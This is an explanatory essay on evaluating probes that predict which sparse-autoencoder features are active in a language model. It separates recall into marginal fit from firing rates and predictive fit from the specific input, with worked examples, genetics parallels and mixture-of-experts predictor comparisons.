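# Marginal fit and predictive probes: testing whether a probe reads what is specific to each input

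## Probes that predict which features are active

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes the next word from them. A probe is a much smaller model that a researcher trains on those numbers to learn what information they contain. Most probes answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Others predict which hundred or so of the language model's thousands of internal features are active on a given text. A probe can do this well either by using information about that text or by naming the features that are active on almost any text, and a single score often cannot distinguish the two.

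### Activations and linear probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds one vector for every token position, called the token's activation vector, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), a comparison of several probe designs, represents a text's activations at one layer as a matrix with a row for each token position and a column for each dimension. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received from the previous layer, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Many probes take their input from the residual stream.

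A linear probe is a direction $\theta$ in the space of activation vectors. Its score for an activation vector $x$ is $\theta^T x$, and a score above some threshold counts as a yes. Each token has its own activation vector, so for a text with many tokens the researcher must first reduce these vectors to one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use the last token's vector in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, because by that point the model has processed all the earlier tokens.

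A probe with more than two possible answers uses a matrix instead of a single direction. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) train probes of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ to predict a token that the model will write several steps later. The activation vector is $h$, $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, $b$ adds a constant to each token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because $b$ is the same for every text, it can store how common each token is in general.

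Training a probe means adjusting its weights until its answers match known labels. A probe with thousands of weights and about a thousand training examples can match the labels partly by chance, so researchers test it on examples they didn't use in training. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues fit a probe by logistic regression on at most 1,024 examples, choose its settings on validation data, and report its score on a separate test set of at least 100 examples. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that gave the same output for every prompt would score 0.5, the same as random guessing, so an answer that ignores the input is easy to spot on these tasks.

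### Sparse autoencoders

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give the standard form in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An encoder computes a code $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{pre}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of the code, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and a feature is active on an input when its entry is positive. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries, setting the rest to zero. Fewer than $k$ features can be active,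 because Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU after the selection, which sets any negative entries among the $k$ largest to zero. They report that the $k$ largest entries are almost always positive for reasonable choices of $k$, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the $k$-th largest is frequently negative as $k$ grows.

Dictionaries can be very large, but few of their entries are active at once. The largest that Gao and colleagues trained, on the activations of GPT-4, has 16 million entries. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a relative of the sparse autoencoder and report around a hundred active features per token position. They prefer the word "feature" for what other papers call a "latent"; the two words mostly refer to the same thing. A feature is similar to a linear probe, except that nobody supplied a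 label for it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a feature in its appendix as a linear projection of the residual stream followed by an activation function.

### The multi-label task

Now let the features themselves be the labels. There are $N$ inputs and $m$ features. For input $i$ the probe receives an activation vector $x_i$ and returns a score for every feature $j$:

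$$s_{ij} = w_j^T x_i + b_j$$

The probe's target is the support $S_i$, the set of features active on input $i$. Together, the supports form a table of zeros and ones with a row per input and a column per feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a binary label matrix of this shape to name features, but there "support" means the number of times a label occurs in the dataset.

Training usually treats each feature as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the errors. But few features are active on any given input, so a probe can score high accuracy without finding any of them. If 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are active on each input, a probe that predicts every feature is inactive will be right 99 percent of the time. Recall, the share of the truly active features that the probe finds, is therefore a more natural measure than accuracy.

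A later layer's features can be predicted from an earlier layer. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit a linear map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream several layers on, at the same token position. They compare the predicted and true vectors along the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned for the later layer. When the map predicts layer 10 from one or four layers earlier, a substantial number of features have an $R^2$ above 0.95, and the match generally weakens over longer distances. They predict the strength of each feature, in a single language model. Predicting only whether each feature is on or off gives the multi-label task, but this loses a useful property of $R^2$, which is zero for a probe that predicts a feature's average every time. Recall has no such zero point, so it can give a probe credit for knowing only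 which features are usually active.

Engineers have trained similar predictors for years, using neurons instead of dictionary features, so that a computer can skip the neurons predicted to be inactive. *ProSparse* (2024) collects about 400,000 pairs of a layer's input and the neuron activity inside that layer, trains a small two-layer network on 95 percent of them and tests it on the rest. It keeps the version with the highest recall, since wrongly skipping an active neuron damages the model's output. *NeuroPrefetcher* (2026) uses information from layer 0 to predict activity in layers 1 to 31 once per generated token, choosing for each layer from a set of typical activation patterns.

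The second version concerns text that the model has not yet written. At a paragraph break, for example, the probe uses the current activation vector to predict which features will be active somewhere in the next paragraph. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a different target. It trains a linear map from the activations at the break to an embedding of 1,024 numbers that summarises the coming paragraph, and a decoder turns the result back into text. The decoded text has an average similarity of 0.55 to the real paragraph, compared with 0.82 for text that the model regenerates from the full context and 0.20 for text that it generates from a blank context. Because a blank context gives 0.20, the activations can't be credited with all of the 0.55.

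Ma and Rui trained probes on general text to predict the token $k$ positions ahead and compared them with a unigram baseline, which uses only how often each token occurs. The probes got worse as $k$ grew, and at $k = 8$ they were indistinguishable from the baseline at every layer of all three models. But the method can work at that distance. When the models were completing rhyming couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word, on average eight tokens away, far better than the general-text probe did at the same distance.

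### Firing rates and universal features

What the unigram baseline is to tokens, the firing rate is to features. The firing rate $p_j$ of feature $j$ is the share of inputs in the dataset on which the feature is active:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,i : j \in S_i\,\}\bigr|$$

Statisticians would call a feature's firing rate its marginal rate, because it is the average of one column of the table and ignores everything else about the inputs. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, calls it density and gives it as a percentage. The firing rates of all features add up to the average number of features active on an input, which limits how many rates can be high. If 100 features are active on each input, at most 111 can have a rate above 0.9.

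A feature is universal if its firing rate in the dataset exceeds a stated threshold, here 90 percent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists six features in sparse autoencoder dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, that fire on between 93.5 and 96.7 percent of tokens, and calls such features "hyperactive". One of the six has an automatically generated description about climate change, and it is unclear why it should fire on nearly every token. The paper uses "universality" for a separate idea, that different models learn the same features. A universal feature as defined here belongs to one dictionary and one dataset, and need not have a counterpart in any other model.

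The activation rate at which a feature counts as common needs to be stated, because usage varies widely. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls features "dense" at rates of 0.1 or more, and Huang and colleagues call a feature common at 0.5 or more. *ContextBench* (2025) needs features that a change of text can switch on, so it discards any with a rate above 0.02 to avoid "always-on" cases.

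A firing rate also depends on what counts as one input. *Many Are My Names* looks at the words "you" and "I" in a conversation and counts a feature as active if it fires at any occurrence. Pooling this way raises the rates, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a feature fires on 2 percent of tokens. If tokens were independent, it would fire at least once in 87 percent of 100-token paragraphs. Because real tokens are not independent, the true figure will usually be lower, but a feature that fires on few tokens can still fire in nearly every paragraph. The rate also depends on the choice of texts, since a feature that responds to French is rare in a mixed collection and nearly universal in a French one. Huang and colleagues estimate their rates on a part of the data that they use for nothing else, which at least keeps the estimate separate from the examples they evaluate.

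### The problem

If 60 features in the earlier dictionary of 10,000 have a firing rate of 0.95, they account for 57 of the 100 active features on an average input. Now suppose that every $w_j$ in the probe's scores $w_j^T x_i + b_j$ is fixed at zero, so that the activations have no influence. Training would bring each constant $b_j$ to $\ln\bigl(p_j/(1-p_j)\bigr)$, which is 2.94 for a rate of 0.95 and −4.60 for a rate of 0.01. The 60 universal features would rank highest for every input, and the probe would find more than half of the average support without using $x_i$ at all. Testing on held-out data would not remove this effect, because the universal features are as common in a test set from the same source as they were in training. Real probes have nonzero weights, but a high evaluation score does not show how much those weights contributed. Marginal fit is the part of that score that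 firing rates alone can account for, and it reflects the dataset as a whole rather than the particular input.

A probe can score well by predicting the features that are active on most inputs, and whether that is a defect depends on what the probe is for. *PowerInfer* (2023), a system for running large models on a consumer graphics card, sizes its neuron predictors partly by how unevenly activity is spread, because where a few neurons account for most of it, "even a compact predictor can achieve high accuracy." That accuracy is enough for an engineer who wants the right neurons computed, but a researcher who wants to know what an earlier layer contains about a later one, or about the next paragraph, also needs to know how much of the accuracy depends on the specific input.

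## Marginal fit and predictive fit

The average number of active features that a probe finds is the sum of its marginal fit and its predictive fit. Marginal fit depends only on how often each feature is active and how often the probe names it. Predictive fit depends on whether the probe names a feature on the same inputs where that feature is active. These are working terms, since probing research does not seem to have standard names for the two quantities.

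### The covariance identity

Suppose a probe names the $k$ features with the highest scores on each input. For a random input from the dataset, let $A_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and let $B_j$ be 1 if the probe names feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $A_j$ is the firing rate $p_j$, and the average of $B_j$ is the naming rate $q_j$. A hit is a named feature that is active, so feature $j$ contributes $A_jB_j$ hits.

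The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging this definition gives the average number of hits from feature $j$:

$$E[A_jB_j] = q_jp_j + \mathrm{Cov}(B_j, A_j)$$

Adding up all the features gives the total:

$$E[\text{hits}] = \sum_j q_jp_j + \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(B_j, A_j)$$

The first sum is the probe's marginal fit and the second is its predictive fit. Marginal fit is the number of hits the probe would average if its lists of features were unrelated to the inputs, and a researcher can estimate it by scoring each list against the support of a different input. The identity is exact, and it holds even if the features are dependent or the probe is nonlinear. If every input has the same number of active features, dividing by that number splits recall in the same way.

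A feature adds nothing to predictive fit if it is always active ($A_j = 1$ on every input) or if the probe always names it. It contributes $q_j$ hits on average in the first case and $p_j$ in the second, all of them marginal. A feature that is nearly always active can add only a little, because the covariance is at most $p_j(1-p_j)$. The probe reaches this maximum by naming the feature exactly when it is active. The maximum is 0.25 for a firing rate of 0.5 and 0.0475 for a rate of 0.95.

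The covariance can also be negative, if the probe names a feature more often on inputs that lack it. Negative terms can cancel positive ones, so the probe may predict some features well even when the total is near zero. A positive total is also not enough to determine what information the probe uses, since a probe that recognised only the topic of a text would have a positive total too.

### A numerical example

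In this example, a dictionary has 1,000 features, and each input activates 50 of them. Thirty are universal, meaning they are always active. The other 20 come from the remaining 970, which are all equally likely to appear, so each of those has a firing rate of 20/970, or about 0.0206. Every probe names 50 features.

A constant predictor names the 30 universal features and a fixed set of 20 others. The universal features give it 30 hits, and the others give it $20 \times 0.0206 = 0.41$ on average, for a total of 30.41 and a recall of 0.61. All of these hits are marginal fit. A perfect probe gets 50 hits. Its naming rates equal the firing rates, so its marginal fit is $30 + 970 \times 0.0206^2$, which is also 30.41. The remaining 19.59 hits are predictive fit, the most any probe can have on this dataset.

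Suppose a trained probe gets 32 hits, 30 of them from the universal features, for a recall of 0.64. The features in its other 20 places all have a rate of 0.0206, so its marginal fit is 30.41 whichever of them fill those places. The remaining 1.59 hits are its predictive fit, which is 8 percent of the possible 19.59.

| Probe | Hits | Recall | Marginal fit | Predictive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
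| Constant predictor | 30.41 | 0.61 | 30.41 | 0 |
| Trained probe | 32 | 0.64 | 30.41 | 1.59 |
| Perfect probe | 50 | 1.00 | 30.41 | 19.59 |
| Finds all 20 non-universal active features, but names no universal ones | 20 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 18.97 |

The probe in the last row has almost perfect predictive fit but lower recall than the constant predictor. It fills 30 of its 50 places with inactive features instead of the universal ones.

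Because the constant predictor predicts the 50 most frequent features, no other probe that predicts 50 features can have a higher marginal fit. A probe that scores higher than the constant predictor must therefore have some predictive fit, unless the difference is sampling noise, but a lower score doesn't rule out a high predictive fit.

### Why training produces marginal fit

A logistic probe converts each score $s$ into a probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. For each feature, training minimises the average of

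$$-A_j \ln \sigma(s) - (1-A_j)\ln(1-\sigma(s))$$

If the activations contain no usable information about feature $j$, the probe does best by giving every input the same score $b_j$. The derivative of the average loss with respect to $b_j$ is then $\sigma(b_j) - p_j$. This is zero when the predicted probability equals the firing rate, so each constant settles at the feature's log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p_j/(1-p_j)\bigr)$. In the example, this is −3.86 for each of the 970 non-universal features. The universal features have no finite solution, so their constants keep rising during training unless a penalty stops them.

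These constants can account for most of the drop in loss during training. If all the scores start at zero, every feature gets a probability of 0.5 and a loss of $\ln 2$, for a total of 693 across the 1,000 features. Setting each constant to its best value reduces the total to 97, a drop of 86 percent, without using the activations. A steep fall in training loss is therefore weak evidence of predictive fit.

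When the weights are zero and the constants are at the log-odds, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_j$ is $-\mathrm{Cov}(x, A_j)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $A_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, and the covariance is taken over the training data. The weights for a feature therefore move away from zero only if its activity covaries with the activations.

A probe without the constants $b_j$ can still achieve marginal fit. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of a fixed vector $c$ and a part $r_i$ that varies with the input. The score is then $w_j^Tc + w_j^Tr_i$, and the first term is the same for every input. If $c$ is much larger than $r_i$, a small weight along $c$ can supply the log-odds while adding little variation to the score across inputs.

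Language models may well have such a component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions at certain token positions, and they cite earlier work showing that these values can be mostly independent of the input. In the middle layers of their ten models, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction. They compute this direction after subtracting the mean, so it is not the fixed vector $c$. Its share of the variance also depends on which tokens they include. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the first position reduces the share from 97 percent to 3 percent. A researcher who wants to do without constants should therefore first subtract the mean activation vector, computed over the positions that the probe reads.

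### A precedent from genetics

Biologists have encountered a similar problem when predicting the effects of genetic changes. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use CRISPR to silence or activate a gene in many cells, then measure the expression of thousands of genes in each cell. A model must predict these measurements for a perturbation absent from its training data. The perturbation corresponds to a probe's input, and the measured genes to the features. The constant predictor outputs the average response to the training perturbations for every new perturbation.

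Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They first trained the models on 100 perturbations of single genes and 62 of 124 perturbations of gene pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. All seven models had larger errors than a baseline that added the two single-gene effects. In a second test, on single genes absent from training, none of the deep models consistently beat the training average. For most genes, the predictions of three models (scGPT, UCE and scBERT) did not vary across perturbations, so they had zero covariance with the true values.

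Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, score the training average itself. They compute the correlation between the predicted and observed differences of each perturbed profile from that of unperturbed cells. The models scGPT and scFoundation were trained first on large collections of single-cell data, then on the perturbations. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, received a description of each perturbed gene's known functions.

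| Dataset | Training average | scGPT | scFoundation | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.739 |
| Norman | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.459 | 0.586 |
| Replogle K562 | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.269 | 0.480 |
| Replogle RPE1 | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.648 |

The training average beat both pretrained models on every dataset. The random forest beat the average on every dataset, so the responses contained something specific to each perturbation that a model could predict. Its lead was larger when the responses were more varied. In the Adamson data, which concern genes with related functions, the median correlation between the responses to two perturbations was 0.662, and the random forest led by only 0.028. In the K562 data, the median correlation was 0.117 and the lead was 0.107. When most perturbations have similar effects, the average predicts nearly all of them well,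 so a better model has little room to improve.

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, removed the shared part of the response from the score. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes relative to unperturbed cells. On that score, predicting the average response beat CPA, GEARS and scGPT on unseen single-gene perturbations in all ten of their datasets. When they measured changes relative to the average perturbed cell instead, the typical similarity between a perturbation's effect and the average effect in the Adamson data fell from 0.76 to 0.05. The models' scores also fell substantially, and scGPT came out marginally ahead of the others. Subtracting the average here does much the same thing as subtracting $q_jp_j$ in the covariance identity, although a correlation does not split into two exact parts as a count of hits does. The change in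 ranking also shows why losing to a constant predictor does not prove that a model has learned nothing about the input.

The choice of training objective can make the problem worse. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained with ordinary squared error tend to predict the average, because most genes barely respond to any given perturbation and the error counts every gene equally. They gave more weight to the genes that distinguish one perturbation from the rest, and scored predictions with a weighted $R^2$ on which the average always scores zero or below. Retraining GEARS with the weighted error raised its median score on the Norman data from −0.068 to 0.555. They acknowledge that this test was relatively easy, since the model had seen all the single-gene effects before predicting the pairs. The improvement was smaller for genes the model had not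 seen.

Researchers still disagree about how much the deep models learn. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint covering 14 datasets and 13 metrics, attributes the earlier negative results largely to poor metrics. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found that correlations on raw gene expression exceeded 0.95 for most datasets, with small differences between models. But scGPT's predictions moved closer to the population average as training continued. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out." The dispute is mainly about which metric to use, and a high score on a metric that rewards predicting the average response cannot settle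 it.

Most of these studies predict amounts rather than on-or-off labels. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, come closer to the feature task by predicting categories, such as whether a gene's expression goes up or down. Their simplest baseline gives each gene its most common label, whatever the perturbation. Its accuracy was 0.62 to 0.80 on curated benchmarks but fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. A constant predictor's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how researchers select the data.

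### Overfitting and class imbalance

Overfitting raises a probe's score only on its training data, whereas marginal fit carries over to new data from the same source. Suppose a probe in the numerical example memorises its training inputs but learns nothing general beyond the firing rates. It gets 50 hits on the training inputs and about 30.41 on new ones. Its predictive fit drops from 19.59 to about zero, while its marginal fit doesn't change.

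Tests for memorisation therefore address a different problem. *Pareto Probing* (2020) measures how much a probe can memorise by training it on shuffled labels and recording its accuracy on those same training examples. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe that had to distinguish one memorised string from one control string reached an accuracy of 1.000 on every model, but only by learning the tokens. Testing the probe on a text it had not seen removed this shortcut.

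Both problems can arise in one study. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) predicted properties of 541 nouns, such as a raven being a bird, from the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to the words. The dataset has 2,526 possible properties and an average of 13.4 per noun. They found that a linear map through 25 intermediate dimensions worked best, whereas earlier studies had typically used 50 to 300 and overfitted. With 25 dimensions, the ten highest-ranked properties had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.25. A baseline that used random numbers in place of the properties scored 0.01. But random numbers do not preserve how common each property is, so the gap includes whatever the map gained from predicting common properties. The researchers conclude that accurate prediction is not enough to show that the word vectors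 encode the properties, partly because the same methods could predict random properties to some degree.

Class imbalance, where one answer to a yes-or-no question is much more common than the other, is a more familiar problem. Researchers can correct for it by balancing the classes or by using a ranking score, such as the one Kantamneni and colleagues use, that gives a constant answer 0.5. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe trained on shuffled labels had an accuracy of 0.4875 and a ranking score of 0.4816, both close to chance.

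With many features, the imbalance that matters is in how common the features are relative to each other. A probe's hits depend on how it ranks the features within each input, so giving common features higher scores helps. Suppose a probe in the numerical example scores every feature by its log-odds, whatever the input. Taken one at a time, each of the 970 non-universal features gets a ranking score of 0.5, because the probe scores it the same whether or not it is active. Ranking the features within each input instead gives 0.80, because the 30 universal features always outrank the inactive features and the other 20 active features tie with the inactive ones.

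Balancing the data doesn't solve this. Choosing inputs so that one feature is active half the time changes how often the others are active, and no choice of inputs can balance a feature that is always active.

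## Recall at a fixed cutoff

Balancing the data cannot remove marginal fit, so a researcher has to measure it. The simplest method is to score a constant predictor on the same test inputs as the probe and compare the two scores. The usual measure is recall at $k$, but a badly chosen $k$ can make the comparison uninformative.

### Recall and its ceiling

Let $T_k(i)$ be the set of $k$ features that the probe scores highest on input $i$. Recall at $k$ is the share of the active features that this set contains, averaged over the inputs:

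$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|T_k(i)\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

A list of $k$ features contains at most $k$ active ones, so recall on an input with support $S$ cannot exceed $\min(k,|S|)/|S|$. With 50 active features, the maximum recall is 0.20 at $k = 10$ and reaches 1 at $k = 50$, so a recall of 0.20 is the best possible at $k = 10$ but poor at $k = 50$.

A common variant divides by $\min(k,|S|)$ instead of $|S|$, so that a perfect probe scores 1 at every cutoff. When $k \le |S|$, this is the same as precision, the share of predicted features that are active. The variant makes scores at different cutoffs easier to compare, but it can make a trivial result look impressive. For example, a constant predictor that always predicts the same ten universal features scores 1.00 at $k = 10$.

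### The best constant guess

A fair comparison needs the strongest constant predictor. If the predictor names the set $C$ on every input, its recall is

$$\sum_{j \in C} E\!\left[\frac{A_j}{|S|}\right]$$

where $A_j$ again marks whether feature $j$ is active. The best choice is therefore the $k$ features with the highest average of $A_j/|S|$. If every support has the same size, this average is $p_j/|S|$, and ranking the features by firing rate gives the right answer.

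Ranking features by firing rate can select the wrong ones when supports vary in size. Suppose 60 percent of the inputs are long texts with 200 active features each, and 40 percent are short texts with 50. One feature is active on exactly the long texts, and another on exactly the short texts. The long-text feature has the higher firing rate, but naming it adds only $0.6/200 = 0.003$ to recall, while naming the short-text feature adds $0.4/50 = 0.008$. Ranking by firing rate would therefore set the baseline too low and make the probe look better by comparison.

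The same rule holds for probes that use the input. In *Multilabel reductions*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2019) studied which ranking of labels is best for each measure, and *Top-K Pairwise Ranking* (2024) extends their result to labels with tied probabilities. For precision at $k$, the best ranking is by each label's probability given the input. For recall at $k$, it is by that probability times the expected value of one over the number of active labels, given that the label is active. Menon and colleagues also show that, in general, no single way of splitting the task into simpler ones is optimal for both measures. A probe trained as a separate yes-or-no classifier for each feature estimates probabilities, so even if perfectly trained, it can fall short of the best possible recall when the number of active features varies.

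Some researchers avoid the complication by pooling, which means dividing the total number of hits over all inputs by the total number of active features. Ranking features by firing rate is then right however many features are active on each input. Pooling gives more weight to inputs with large supports, so the probe and the constant predictor must be scored with the same version of recall.

The ranking should come from the training data. In the example with 970 equally common features, some would appear more often than others in any sample by chance. With 1,000 test inputs, the 20 most frequent would each be active on about 31 inputs instead of the expected 20.6. A constant predictor that chose these 20 from the test set would average about 0.63 hits per input from them instead of 0.41.

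### The constant predictor's score by cutoff

In the running example, where each input activates 50 of the 1,000 features, the constant predictor selects the 30 universal features first, then fills any remaining places with features whose firing rate is 0.0206.

| Cutoff $k$ | Constant predictor | Ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.608 | 1 | 0.392 |
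| 100 | 0.629 | 1 | 0.371 |
| 500 | 0.794 | 1 | 0.206 |

No probe can beat the constant predictor at $k = 10$ or $k = 30$, because the constant predictor already has the highest possible recall. A probe that found ten of the rarer active features on every input would be reading a great deal from the activations, but its recall at 10 would still be 0.20, the same as the constant predictor's. A cutoff no larger than the universal set therefore cannot separate predictive fit from marginal fit. Real universal features are not quite always active, so the constant predictor falls slightly below the ceiling. With the 60 universal features of the earlier 10,000-feature dictionary, and exactly 100 features active on every input, it scores 0.57 at $k = 60$, against a ceiling of 0.60.

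The gap between the ceiling and the constant predictor's recall is widest when $k$ equals the number of active features. For smaller $k$, each increase of 1 in $k$ raises the ceiling by $1/|S|$ and the constant predictor's recall by $p/|S|$, where $p$ is the firing rate of the next feature on its list. For larger $k$, the ceiling stays at 1 while the constant predictor's recall keeps rising, until at $k = 1{,}000$ every predictor includes every feature and has recall 1.

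### A skill score

Dividing a probe's lead over the constant predictor by the largest possible lead puts the two reference points at 0 and 1:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{R - R_{\text{constant}}}{R_{\text{ceiling}} - R_{\text{constant}}}$$

This gives recall the zero point that $R^2$ already has. The trained probe's recall of 0.64 at $k = 50$ gives a skill of $(0.64 - 0.608)/(1 - 0.608) = 0.081$. This matches the probe's 8 percent of the possible predictive fit because its marginal fit happens to equal the constant predictor's. At $k = 10$ and $k = 30$ the denominator is zero, so the score is undefined, which is a sign that the cutoff is too small.

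A negative skill is harder to interpret. The probe that found all 20 non-universal active features but none of the universal ones had a recall of 0.40, which gives a skill of −0.53 despite almost perfect predictive fit. Residual recall, which leaves out the universal features, is a better measure for such a probe.

Skill also depends on the cutoff, sometimes strongly. Suppose the probe with a recall of 0.64 ranks the 30 universal features first, followed by 200 others in random order, a shortlist that always includes the 20 active ones. At $k = 50$, the top $k$ features include 20 from the shortlist, and 2 of those are hits. At $k = 100$, they include 70 from the shortlist, and 7 of those are hits, so recall is 0.74 and skill is 0.30. At $k = 230$, they include the whole shortlist, and skill is 1.00.

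A different probe could have the same recall of 0.64 at $k = 50$ by reliably finding one or two of the 20 and ordering the rest at random. Its skill at $k = 230$ would still be about 0.08. The two probes contain very different amounts of information about the input, but we can't distinguish them using only a score at $k = 50$.

### Choosing the cutoff

A researcher who picks $k$ after seeing the results could describe the shortlist probe's skill as 0.08 or as 1.00, and both figures would be correct. Fixing $k$ before the evaluation prevents this. The number of active features is a natural default, since the gap is widest there. If that number varies across inputs, the average will usually do. It is also possible to set $k$ to each input's own number of active features, but then the evaluation gives the probe that number without the probe having to predict it.

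The intended use can also determine the cutoff. An engineer with memory for 100 features has good reason to report recall at 100, however many are active. If nothing determines $k$ in advance, the researcher can choose it on validation data and report recall on a separate test set, or fix several cutoffs beforehand and report recall at each. *SpecPrefetch* (2026), a system for loading parts of a model before the model uses them, takes the second approach, reporting recall with fewer candidates than the model will use, with the same number, and with more.

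### Predicting future tokens

Ma and Rui used a fixed cutoff and a frequency baseline for their future-token probes. On general text, they measure top-5 accuracy, the share of positions where the correct token is among the probe's five highest-scored tokens. Only one token is correct at each position, so this is recall at 5 with a support of one. The maximum score is 1, and the best constant guess is the five most common tokens. No token is correct at every position, so a probe can score higher than this guess.

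They drew 1,000 training sequences and 200 validation sequences from The Pile, a large collection of text, and had each model continue them by always picking the most probable next token. For each combination of layer and distance, they trained a separate probe to predict the token that far ahead. They calculated the unigram baseline's frequencies from the models' own completions. This was sensible, because a baseline built from ordinary English could have been weaker just because its frequencies came from different text.

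At eight tokens the probes only matched this baseline, so all of their accuracy there could be marginal fit. With about 21,000 validation positions, the 95 percent interval extends only about 0.005 either side of the estimate. This understates the uncertainty, because it treats positions within the same completion as independent.

Ma and Rui conclude that activations do not generally contain plans for text that far ahead. The result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the probes had little training data for their size. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has activation vectors with 5,376 dimensions and a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so each probe has 1.4 billion weights. If the training completions were about as long as the validation ones, those weights were fitted on only about 105,000 positions. A probe trained on more data might have found evidence of such plans.

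For rhyming couplets, they trained on 1,000 examples and validated on 200. They again reported top-5 accuracy, but gave no frequency baseline for the rhyme words. The baseline from general text doesn't apply here. A few words such as "night" could end many of the couplets, and a probe that always named the five most common endings might then score well. Some of the large advantage over the general-text probes could therefore be marginal fit.

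Their comparison between positions is more convincing. They trained one probe on the activations at the line break and another on those at the first word of the second line, both to predict the same rhyme word. A constant guess would score the same at either position because it uses no activations. The line-break probe was more accurate by 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B and by 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model. Firing rates alone can't explain a gap of 0.38 unless the weaker probe did worse than a constant guess, which is possible with so few examples. The 0.38 is also the largest gap at any layer, and choosing the layer after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the gap.

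### Predicting active experts

The closest large-scale counterpart to predicting features is predicting experts in mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer in these models consists of many separate networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If the experts don't all fit in a graphics card's memory, engineers try to predict which ones the model will use next and load them early. Every token activates the same number of experts at a given layer, so the best constant guess is the experts that fire most often at that layer.

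Reported recalls are high. *OD-MoE* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists recalls of 0.84 for DAOP, 0.86 for AdapMoE and 0.91 for HOBBIT, three earlier predictors. Its own predictor is a compressed copy of the entire model that runs ahead of the original, so it is not a probe in the usual sense. Its recall is between 0.957 and 0.999, depending on the amount of compression.

In *SeqMoE*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the sequence of experts a model has used so far, which experts it will use at every layer for the next token. The network predicts three more experts than the model activates, which makes high recall easier to achieve than if it predicted the exact number. On GPT-OSS-120B, for example, it predicts 7 experts to find 4, so about 48 percent of its predictions are wrong even though its recall is 0.908.

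| Predictor | Model | Experts active | Experts named | Reported recall | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OD-MoE | Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 2 | 0.957–0.999 | 0.250 |
| SeqMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 11 | 0.909 | 0.086 |
| SeqMoE | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8 of 256 | 11 | 0.884 | 0.043 |
| SeqMoE | GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 7 | 0.908 | 0.055 |
| SeqMoE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 of 256 | 9 | 0.858 | 0.035 |

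The random guesses in the last column assume that every expert is equally likely. A guess based on firing rates would do better, but neither paper reports one at the same cutoff. *Remoe* (2025) includes a baseline that predicts each expert's past share of use, but scores it by how closely the predicted shares match the real ones, not by recall. *MoE-GPS* (Ma, Du and Chen, 2025) tests the right baseline, a predictor that always names the most frequent expert, but shows its accuracy only as an unlabelled point on a plot.

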